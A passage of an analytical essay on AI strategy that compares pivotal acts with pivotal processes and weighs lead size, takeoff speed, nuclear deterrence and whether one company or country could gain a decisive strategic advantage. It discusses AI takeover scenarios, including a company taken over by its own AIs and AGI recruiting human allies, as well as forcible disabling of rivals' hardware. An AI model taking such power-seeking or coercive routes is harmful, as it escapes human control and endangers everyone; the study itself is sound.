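# Lead Size, Takeoff Speed and Offense–Defense Balance: What Decides Between a Pivotal Act and a Pivotal Process

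## What are pivotal acts and pivotal processes, and what decides between them?

In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is one large action by a single actor that moves humanity off a dangerous path, for example by stopping all rival development of dangerous AI. In a pivotal process, many actors bring about the same kind of change in many steps. Advocates offer both as ways to end the acute risk period, when someone could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and they fear an unaligned AGI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. One careful developer building a safe AGI does not end the period, because the next developer may be less careful.

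*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, traces the term "pivotal act" to a 2015 article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations, and dates its wider use to 2021. The Arbital definition is deliberately strict and covers only actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Without this limit, almost any good deed would qualify, because almost anything affects AI risk through a long enough chain of effects. Curing cancer does not count, but scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running the copies at ten thousand times normal speed would. Although this would not save anyone by itself, it would give the copies nearly two centuries to work on making AI safe in one week of outside time. In practice, people mostly use the term for acts that end the acute risk period.

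### Why weak measures might only buy months

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case that someone has to carry out a pivotal act. He argues that a dangerous capability would spread quickly because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, an agreement among the big developers to hold back would postpone the danger until a weaker actor gained the same ability, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

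A safe but weak system then doesn't help, because it does nothing to stop the next builder. In Yudkowsky's usual example, Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory, catches up and destroys the world six months later. So whoever has AGI while few others do must use it for something powerful enough to stop the rest. His usual example of such an act is burning all the GPUs in the world. He does not recommend this. Nanomachines that hunt down chips all over the planet would be needlessly hard to align, and he chose the example as a mild overestimate of the power a real act would require.

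His argument depends mostly on the claim that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning uses of AI too weak to be dangerous yet strong enough to stop every other project. If modest ability were enough to stop the other projects, people could do it today without AI. They cannot, because other actors of roughly equal strength oppose them. Stopping the other projects therefore takes a system that can work out what its makers could not, and such a system is strong enough to be dangerous. Its makers also cannot rely on trial and error, because other people would notice if they made a thousand failed attempts to burn all GPUs.

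Yudkowsky's intervals range from six months to three years in different passages, and he supports none of them with measurements. The length matters because, in his argument, a short interval makes a pivotal act necessary, since slower remedies would come too late. It also makes the act very hard to carry out, since the leader must build, align and use an enormously powerful system before the interval ends. The premise about opposition was accurate enough in 2022, when few governments took the danger seriously, but it would fail if the more powerful ones began to.

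### Critch's reply

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had challenged that premise some weeks earlier, in April 2022. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) argues against the view that a team with an aligned AGI should forcibly shut down all other AGI projects, whether by hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, mass media campaigns or threats. Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that, if other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first team must therefore stop them itself. He argues that well before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people. It can show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and the outsiders can then help to regulate the field. The usual argument warns of what happens if "the group" allows rival projects to continue, and Critch would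 replace "the group" with "the world".

Much of his case is that intending a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that plans to disable its competitors has to hire people who will tolerate hostility toward everyone else. Outside partners stop trusting it, and its members stop trusting one another as staff come and go. Competitors learn of the plan from departing employees, fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and race harder. Once the laboratory has a powerful technology, its people will feel pressure to use it before someone shuts them down.

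Critch still thinks humanity should have ways to disable hardware by force in an emergency, such as with electromagnetic pulses if an AGI leaks onto the internet or an irresponsible nation builds one unsafely. But he does not want AGI developers to be the ones planning this.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), published twelve days after *AGI Ruin*, named the alternative to a pivotal act and separated the outcome from the way people reach it. Its example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of non-nuclear pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each did a part, with one designing the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions.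 The same equipment would be in place at the end either way.

Critch quotes Yudkowsky's passage on weak acts and agrees with it, but draws the opposite lesson. He argues that if every act strong enough to work is dangerous, no single actor should attempt one. A process can change the world piece by piece rather than all at once, and it causes less alarm about people who intend to remake the world by themselves. He does not promise that humanity will manage the coordination, and he asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that the immune system would be enough.

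### The exchange under Critch's post

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, raising the issues Critch had set aside. He asked what "way more secure" means, who runs the emitters, how they monitor every computer in the world, and what happens to countries that refuse. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about these things being scary, and that a proposal can sound gentler just because it is vaguer.

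Another commenter, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, argued that hardened machines with fixed code and very limited inputs can be close to unhackable, and that designing them doesn't require a superhuman AI. A detector of rogue AI is harder to secure because it has to read traffic that an attacker controls. An imprecise detector will shut down harmless computers if it fires too readily and miss rogue systems if it fires too slowly. Keeping it precise would probably require constant updates, and each update gives attackers a new way in. The engineer also asked what the system would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia if those governments had never agreed to the plan.

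Yudkowsky's questions are fair, because a system that destroys other people's computers is coercive even if many institutions share the work. But Critch's main point still holds, since a network that many governments have openly agreed to would frighten rivals less than a secret plan inside one company. Critch still needs to name a concrete outcome that would end the acute risk period and that a process could actually reach. A commenter on the April post had argued more bluntly that people who favor acts generally do so because they doubt that anyone can persuade the United Nations to care, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan.

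Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected to ruling out pivotal acts in advance, though he thought people should choose a process if they found one that was likelier to work. He suggested milder acts than destroying hardware, such as emulating human brains in software and running thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers, who could monitor AGI projects and step in locally. He also distinguished between making each AGI project safer and making the world safer. A rule against pivotal acts could make each project less dangerous but leave the world in more danger. Similarly, when the US Food and Drug Administration blocked many tests early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it lowered the risk that a test would do harm but raised the harm from the disease. Extra partners and procedures slow down the careful projects, which Bensinger expected to be behind already.

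Another commenter attributed the disagreement to two cruxes. The first was continuity. People who expect AI and the world around it to change smoothly can picture many small shifts adding up to safety, while people who expect sharp turns look for one in the right direction. The second was the probability of disaster by default, since someone who thinks the present course is almost certainly fatal will accept a riskier plan. Bensinger disagreed in part. He said he had no general belief in jumps, but thought that AGI was an invention that would work at some point after not working, and that general intelligence was unusually powerful. He also did not see a pivotal act as a gamble, and compared it to the one key that fits a particular lock. Bensinger put about 2–5% on processes being how the future is saved, if it is saved, while the other commenter put about 2–5% on deliberately planned acts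 being the solution.

### Lead, takeoff speed and offense–defense balance

People who had read the same arguments gave such different odds largely because they had different pictures of the situation in which someone first builds AGI. Three features of that situation matter most.

The lead is how far the first developer is ahead of the next one, measured, for example, in the months the next one needs to reach the leader's current position. A long lead favors a pivotal act because the leader has time to prepare and carry it out before anyone can copy or block it. An extreme lead gives the developer what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, an edge large enough for complete world domination.

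Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff favors a pivotal act, because legislatures, standards bodies and treaty negotiators may not finish anything before the danger arrives. A slow takeoff gives them time and evidence to act on. A takeoff can be smooth, with no sudden jumps, and still be fast. Smoothness also affects the choice, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is among those who reject the idea of a single decisive act.

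The offense–defense balance is how easily attackers succeed against defenders when both have similar resources and technology. If attack is much easier, one reckless developer anywhere can cause a catastrophe, so somebody has to stop all of them, which favors an act. If defense keeps up, the world can survive a few reckless developers while many institutions gradually strengthen its protection. A commenter on Critch's April post asked why advocates of acts assume that attackers have such a large advantage. A leading safe project might deploy vaccines against engineered viruses, deter attackers by threatening to shut down any AI that tries to harm many people, and help rivals reach agreements. The commenter, who has since withdrawn the original comment, conceded there that safety takes time and money, so less careful projects might overtake the safe one. Good defensive technology is therefore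 less useful if the developer that would supply it cannot keep its lead.

A longer lead also makes a pivotal act more feasible but less urgent, as Yudkowsky's intervals suggested. If rivals are six months behind, an act looks urgent but is barely feasible. If they are ten years behind, an act is far more feasible, but the leader could spend those years persuading governments.

### Between one actor and many

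Few real plans would be purely a pivotal act or purely a pivotal process. Another commenter under the April post described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned, planet-sized computer in a basement would need nobody's consent, while a ruler who had already taken over the world politically would need no AI. Neither case is plausible, so a realistic strategy needs some of both abilities, and more of one if it has less of the other. Critch welcomed the point and said he had thought of writing about the boundary between doing the most good unilaterally and respecting other people's consent.

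A company-led effort to stop rivals without outside help is the closest to a pivotal act. The company has no legal authority over its rivals, so it would depend almost entirely on technical superiority and would probably have to break the law. A company that only gathers evidence and gives it to regulators, as Critch proposes, is close to a pivotal process.

A state-led effort falls between a pivotal act and a pivotal process. A government can license, inspect and close down developers on its own territory without superhuman AI, and this may look like ordinary regulation, with legislators, courts and agencies taking part. It has no such authority abroad. A state that used AI to disable foreign data centers would be committing a pivotal act, just as a company would, though the state would also have military backing.

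Treaty-led efforts are closest to a pivotal process, because many governments have to agree and each carries out its own share. But a treaty could create a single body with the power to shut down any computing center that breaks the rules. If that body acted everywhere on one day, the step would look much like a pivotal act. The number of actors and the number of steps can therefore vary separately. Critch's worries about fear and racing depend mostly on how many actors have consented, while his hope of changing the world piecemeal depends on how many steps they take.

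## How large a lead would a decisive act require?

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, distinguishes between having a decisive strategic advantage and using it. A project that could dominate the world may choose not to. If it does suppress its competitors, it forms a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, or even a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves. A pivotal act requires less than world domination, since it only has to keep others from building dangerous AI. But stopping every government and company from building something they want is not much easier, so estimates of the lead needed for world domination are a rough guide to the lead needed for a pivotal act.

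Bostrom argues that the lead required depends on the speed of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins, so a lead of a month or two is plenty. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects go through it together and none gets far enough ahead. A takeoff of intermediate length could go either way. In Bostrom's example, a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and it starts six months before its nearest rival. After nine months it reaches the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and it takes three more months to finish. The rival is then still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom concludes that a six-month lead would be decisive in this case, though he chose the lengths of the two phases for illustration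 and had no data for them.

### Gaps in twentieth-century technology races

To see what gaps are plausible, Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
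| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The 36-month gap listed for the fusion bomb does not match the dates beside it. It fits the first Soviet two-stage bomb, tested in November 1955, better than the simpler device of 1953.

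Bostrom concludes from these cases that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. The average is about 26 months, but in three of the races the follower caught up within four months, and in the other three it needed at least three years. Followers often had help from spies and published information, and sometimes learning that the project was possible was enough.

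None of these leads gave anyone control of the world, including the four years in which only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage then, or been able to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favored launching or threatening a first strike to stop others from building the bomb. The government instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, under which it would have given up its monopoly to an international agency and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could easily outvote him.

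People still disagree about whether the American nuclear monopoly was decisive. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks the United States could probably have kept the Soviet Union from getting the bomb but did not press its advantage. A commenter on *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, doubts this. The commenter argues that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might only have pushed Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

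A decisive act requires willingness as well as capability. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale recounts that American plans for a preventive war never got beyond a strategy exercise, and that President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people who would die. Pimpale therefore narrows Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, so that an actor has one only if it can halt every rival's progress toward stronger technology while continuing its own, and might plausibly bring itself to do so. A method that kills enormous numbers of people could then count as an advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. This definition is more useful for assessing pivotal acts, because a careful developer would reject many of the actions a long lead made possible.

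### Thirty industrial years in a few months

The best-known attempt to quantify the necessary lead is forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He wanted to show that one project could pull decisively ahead even without a sudden jump in AI, so he accepted his opponents' premise for the sake of argument. That premise was Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

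He argued that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have taken over the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. To express such mismatches, he used chess's Elo ratings, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 stood about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a modern squadron in a dogfight against planes 30 years older would be limited only by its ammunition.

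The last step is a division. If a 30-year lead was enough at industrial speed, and the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, then

necessary lead = 30 years ÷ speed-up.

With a tenfold speed-up, the required lead is three years, and with a hundredfold speed-up it is 0.3 years (just under four months). Leads of that size are fairly common among technology projects, so Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage in a soft takeoff at 30% or more. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he kept the range of 0.3 to 3 years but retracted his argument that a project could hold such a lead while everyone sped up.

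That range is so wide that the answer depends almost entirely on the speed-up. Kokotajlo sketched a leader whose one-year lead narrows to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That would require progress 30 to 300 times faster than the old speed. At 10 to 100 times, six months would be worth only 5 to 50 years. For six months to be worth the full 30 years, progress would have to be 60 times faster. The research organization Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describes the coming acceleration as "a century in a decade", which is tenfold. At that rate, a six-month lead is worth five years, far less than Kokotajlo's historical cases require.

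A reader of Kokotajlo's post objected to its historical premise, arguing that a German army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would advance through Europe as fast as its tanks could travel but would soon run out of fuel. Germany did not have enough fuel and munitions in reserve to finish the conquest, and 1910 industry could not have supplied fuel and steel in the quantity or quality the army's machines needed. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could conquer western Europe first and use the factories there, or rebuild its economy in a year or two, but he eventually conceded that the reader might be right.

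The same reader pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States invaded a country whose serious weapons were mostly left over from a war that ended in 1989. The Americans had an overwhelming technological lead and still lost politically.

An AI project would be in much the same position as that army. Its designs might be years ahead, but it would still buy chips, electricity and machine tools from suppliers without that lead. A technological lead could still be useful, but this dependence weakens the case for dividing by 10 or 100, which works only if everything the leader needs speeds up equally. Research might go 100 times faster, but building a power station, running a military exercise or holding a vote in parliament would not.

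### What the leader has to do with its time

A lead is useful only if the leader can finish the act before a rival catches up. Pimpale defines a breakout time for every route to world domination, which is how long someone would have to control a superintelligence to carry it out. A rogue employee might have a few hours, and the leaders of a coup a few days. A careful developer needs much longer because it has more to do.

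It first has to confirm that its system can do what the act requires. Then it has to make the system trustworthy enough to be given the job, prepare whatever equipment, access and permissions the plan depends on, and execute the plan. Afterwards it has to keep the effect in place, since a rival that loses its computers can buy or build new ones. The work up to the end of execution has to fit inside the lead:

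confirm + make trustworthy + prepare + execute ≤ lead.

The sum excludes the work of keeping the effect in place because that work has no natural end. An act that stops only today's rivals has to be repeated for every new one.

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, a developer is four months ahead of its rival. Even on the generous assumption that its system is already trustworthy, it needs seven months: two to test the system, four to prepare and one to execute. The rival catches up two months into the preparations, and the act fails although the leader made no mistakes.

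AI labor could shorten this, but some parts more than others. Suppose that half of the testing and half of the preparation, three of the seven months in total, consist of thinking, such as writing tests, reading results and drawing up designs. The other four months are spent waiting for trials to run, factories to deliver and people to agree, and on the execution itself. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, those three months shrink to about nine days and the total falls to 4.3 months, which is still longer than the lead. Even if the thinking were instant, the other four months would use up the entire lead.

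Testing may be the hardest stage to speed up. AI systems can write and run tests quickly, but a developer that lets a system check its own reliability must already trust it. Also, no one can rehearse the act at full scale without revealing it. Preparation is quick if the plan needs only software but slow if it needs new hardware. Execution could take minutes for a purely digital act or years for one that works by persuading the public. AI is well suited to monitoring for new projects afterwards, but people would still have to accept being monitored.

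Secrecy also affects the timing. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that work even after rivals learn of them, as nuclear weapons do, from those that become useless once rivals know. An actor with the first kind may be able to win very quickly by threat alone, but it has to announce itself and may provoke an attack. Pimpale cites the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states which expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage would sabotage the leading project first. The project's data centers are currently easy targets. If states would do this, the usable lead ends when a rival becomes alarmed, which could be well before it catches up.

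The example left out the time for making a system trustworthy, which Yudkowsky considers the main obstacle. In *AGI Ruin*, he thinks people would probably need six months to build an aligned superintelligence even if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that really work. Adding those six months brings the example to thirteen months, and the work would take longer without the textbook.

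In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said that a handful of cooperating projects could do nothing to stop somebody else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later". He thought a handful of major governments couldn't either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars. A two-year lead would be long enough to cover the thirteen months, but a three-month lead would run out halfway through the textbook.

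### A company or a major power?

The necessary lead also depends on who holds it. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do it.

He gave his reasons in a guest note to Grace's summary. A small group with a technological advantage will normally still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. It will also usually sell its technology, because wider use earns more money. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need its productivity to rise about 10,000-fold to outcompete everyone else. He added in the comments that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that governments would be more likely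 to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm seize theirs.

The multiple falls as the budget grows, so by the same arithmetic a company that spends a hundred billion dollars needs a hundredfold rise. Another commenter replied to Christiano that a project need not outproduce the world to control it, since overpowering the main armed forces might be enough. A pivotal act is narrower still, because it targets only AI projects. But Christiano's point about seizure is harder to answer. Bostrom expects governments to nationalize any project on their territory that seems close to a takeoff, and perhaps to steal or destroy projects abroad. A company with a two-year lead over its nearest competitor might therefore have only weeks to act before its own government steps in.

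Kokotajlo answered that companies do not have to fight governments. He could imagine a company taking over the US government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery". In an earlier exchange he had pointed to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each of which began with a few hundred men. Other readers noted that European diseases and large numbers of local rebels also helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo thought an AGI would find human allies in the same way. But he usually has in mind a company that its own AIs have already taken over, so his argument describes how a catastrophe might happen and offers little help to a careful company that wants to prevent one.

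A government in the lead has fewer of these problems, since it has legal authority over companies at home and its act has to overcome only foreign projects. Some of those projects will belong to states with nuclear weapons.

### Rivals with nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence increases the lead a decisive act would require, because a state that could win every conventional battle might still lose its cities. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, make this argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A state deters attackers through its secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. To remove that ability, an attacker would have to destroy all of the state's weapons at once, cut them off from the people who give the orders,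 or intercept them in flight.

A first strike that almost succeeds would not be decisive. A single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one has gained very little. In a written summary of the interview, its host Luisa Rodriguez said that even a first strike that was 95% effective would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. Against 300 warheads, such a strike would leave 15. If 95% is instead the chance of finding each target, and those chances are independent, an attacker facing ten submarines at sea would find all ten only about 60% of the time.

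Winter-Levy said that specialists disagree. Most academics think 90% is little better than nothing, but the US government has long followed a policy of damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, a strike that is only mostly effective still makes American threats more believable. Rodriguez found this fairly persuasive. But losing even two cities would hardly count as success for a developer trying to prevent a catastrophe.

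Deterrence also slows the act. No one can test a disarming strike in advance, so a leader would have to trust a claim of certainty based on models and simulations. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept and act on an AI system's assurance that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy argues that testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy would lag behind the technology even if the breakthrough came overnight. Meanwhile, the threatened state can respond with cheap measures such as decoys, which do not require AI as good as the attacker's.

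How much a lead is worth in this setting depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage compared with how fast the threatened state adapts. A very fast takeoff could give the leader time to act before the other side reacts. The leader would have the most time if its advantage came from better analysis of data it already collects, since rivals might not notice, while new sensors across an ocean or a large missile defense would be visible for months or years beforehand.

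Other writers expect much more from a lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, unlike a country that leads only in a technology such as stealth aircraft. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large enough gap could undo mutual assured destruction. The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in such claims, including the idea that superintelligence could open windows for a disarming strike. If progress is gradual, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case, because defenders would have time to respond. They accept that a very fast takeoff could change the calculation, and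 nobody has a historical case to check this against.

A pivotal act need not involve a nuclear strike. A state might only disable foreign data centers. But the target would have to believe that the attack would go no further, even while losing a technology it considered vital. Winter-Levy's general rule is that pressure on a nuclear state's core interests risks escalation. The attacker therefore needs either an advantage so complete that retaliation is impossible or a target that agrees to stop. Pimpale counts the second possibility as a decisive strategic advantage too. His example is an enforceable treaty that creates a joint international AI project and punishes defectors, giving the project's collective leadership the advantage. Kokotajlo likewise hoped that a project with an aligned AI would decline to take over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized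 AGI projects. A lead used this way has to last long enough for a negotiation, but it does not have to make a first strike safe.

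## Does a lead grow or shrink when progress speeds up?

Kokotajlo withdrew his claim that a project could hold its lead while everyone sped up because he had found a mistake that none of his commenters had caught. As he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. An idea lead is the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and its rival lacks. A clock-time lead is how long the rival needs to reach the point where the leader is now. Dividing one by the rival's speed gives the other:

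clock-time lead = idea lead ÷ ideas the rival gains per year.

If the leader is 50 ideas ahead and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, the lead is six months. If the rival speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, a 50-idea lead shrinks to about 18 days. To keep a six-month lead, the leader would have to be 500 ideas ahead.

### Hoarded and shared ideas

In Kokotajlo's model, each project discovers ideas and decides whether to hoard them or share them with everyone. Only projects that discover a hoarded idea themselves can use it. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones.

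If every project hoards all its ideas, the leader's idea lead grows, because it starts with more ideas and so discovers new ones faster. But its clock-time lead stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp, one entering three seconds after the other. The first car stays three seconds ahead, but the distance between them grows. If each car gains three meters per second of speed every second, the gap is 22.5 meters four seconds after the first car enters and 76.5 meters after ten seconds.

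Real projects share many ideas, so Kokotajlo also considers a leader that finds only 10% of its ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public research. In the car analogy, a strong wind supplies 90% of the first car's acceleration and pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The leader gains 1,000 ideas a year and starts 50 ahead. Its rival gets all the public ideas but finds none of its own, an assumption that favors the leader.

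| Share of new ideas the leader finds and hoards | Ideas the rival gains per year | Clock-time lead at the start | Time until the lead is six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 20 days | 4 years |
| 30% | 700 | 26 days | 1 year |
| 50% | 500 | 37 days | 5 months |

Kokotajlo concludes that a project responsible for only a small part of general progress would struggle to keep a three-year lead through a soft takeoff, almost as much as it would have struggled to stretch a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He still thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He gives no calculation for the 30% figure, but the table shows why the leader's share of discoveries matters so much.

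The correction also changes what follows from his claim that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up. At 100 ideas a year, the 30-year lead he started from equals 3,000 ideas. At 1,000 ideas a year, the world produces those 3,000 ideas in three years, so the necessary lead in clock time falls tenfold. But the lead that the leader's own 50 ideas provide also falls tenfold, so it still has only one-sixtieth of the lead it needs. Faster progress helps the leader only if its hoard of ideas also grows.

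A reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate the world depends on the size of a lead in ideas rather than in clock time. Kokotajlo thought a model built on ideas would probably be better than his own, which he called "a bit janky". He wanted data showing that the years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year, but had none.

### A small lead that becomes a large one

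In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that a country could extend a modest economic lead until it produced more than 99% of the world's output, without attacking anyone.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. But if AI could do both mental and physical work, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would keep getting faster. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. He represents the faster growth with the equation

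Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years and k sets the strength of the feedback. The equation implies that output grows at the rate kY, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The next table uses k = 0.05, a leader that starts at 1.2 and a follower that starts at 1.0.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Clock-time lead |
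|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 years |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.3 years |
| 15 | 12 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 years |
| 16 | 30 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 years |

In year 16, the leader's output is 30 and growing at 150% a year, while the follower's is growing at 25%. The follower reaches 30 in year 19.3, a lag of 3.3 years, which is also how long it took to reach the leader's original output of 1.2. Like the two cars on the ramp, the countries stay the same time apart while the ratio of their sizes grows. Davidson measures the ratio, and Kokotajlo's correction concerns the time gap.

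In both models, if the two countries have the same technology and trade freely, they grow at the same rate and the leader remains 1.2 times as large. The follower is then about a quarter of a doubling behind, which is about three years when output doubles every 12 years but only about three months when it doubles every year. So a lead grows in size and stays the same in time if the leader keeps its advances to itself, but shrinks in time if everyone shares them.

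Both measures matter for a pivotal act. A leader with six times its rival's output, or a far better AI, is better able to overcome resistance. But however large that advantage is, the leader still has to finish the work that AI cannot speed up within its clock-time lead.

The ratio cannot grow forever either. Davidson's equation gives the leader infinite output after 16 years and eight months, so something has to slow its growth before then. If growth stopped for both countries at an output of 30, the follower would reach that level 3.3 years after the leader. Davidson accepts that followers would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. He suggests that the leader could prevent this by first taking unclaimed resources. These are mainly in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But he is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output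 could take much more than 60% of them.

### What could stop a country from outgrowing the world

Trade is the first obstacle Davidson considers. Countries that trade extensively grow as one economy, so a leader that cut itself off would compete with everyone else combined. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country gained access to the new AI at the same time, the countries producing the other three-quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow the United States. The leader therefore has to start with more than half of world output.

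Davidson finds this plausible because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, because multiplying the current American share of a quarter by eight would give twice the world's output. That ratio is now 1:3, and raising it to 8:3 would give the United States 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

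But no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries, and if the United States were cut off from the Dutch company ASML, it would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the United States had more than half of world output before the break, it would still have more than half afterwards and could still pull away. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of a break to win better terms. He argues that if output eventually doubled every year or even every week, a few weeks of slower growth would be worth accepting in exchange for dominance.

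This answer assumes that everyone suffers equally. In a later exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around ASML by stealing its data, buying the company or paying its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson expected that building rival machines would still take many months, a serious delay for a leader only six months ahead.

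Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than trade or self-sufficiency. A leader has to discover new technology, but its followers can copy it, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Even an announcement can help followers. When OpenAI presented its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computation to answer questions. Davidson thinks this graph alone made it much easier to build similar systems. Buyers can also take a phone or a robot apart to see how it works.

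The leader's own companies would help technology spread, because they could make a lot of money abroad. An American company might have plenty of AI engineers, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to use German factories to build better robots. Those robots are then in Germany and can build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales, and American AI companies might lose those sales to Chinese ones.

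Davidson concludes that a country or bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He calls this the most uncertain part of his argument. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their export controls on AI chips. A small group might also seize power in the United States and use obedient AIs to run the government and economy. But a majority bloc could split afterwards. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold such a bloc together.

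A single company could more easily keep its technology to itself, but it would need physical capital. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. To outgrow the world, a company that acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival matched its AI would need its capital to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. He had estimated that capital would double about once a year after AGI, and at that rate the company would take nearly nine years to reach $400 trillion. He later judged faster doubling more plausible if AI had first greatly improved its own software, but he still considers a company outgrowing the world unlikely.

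### Can copying keep up?

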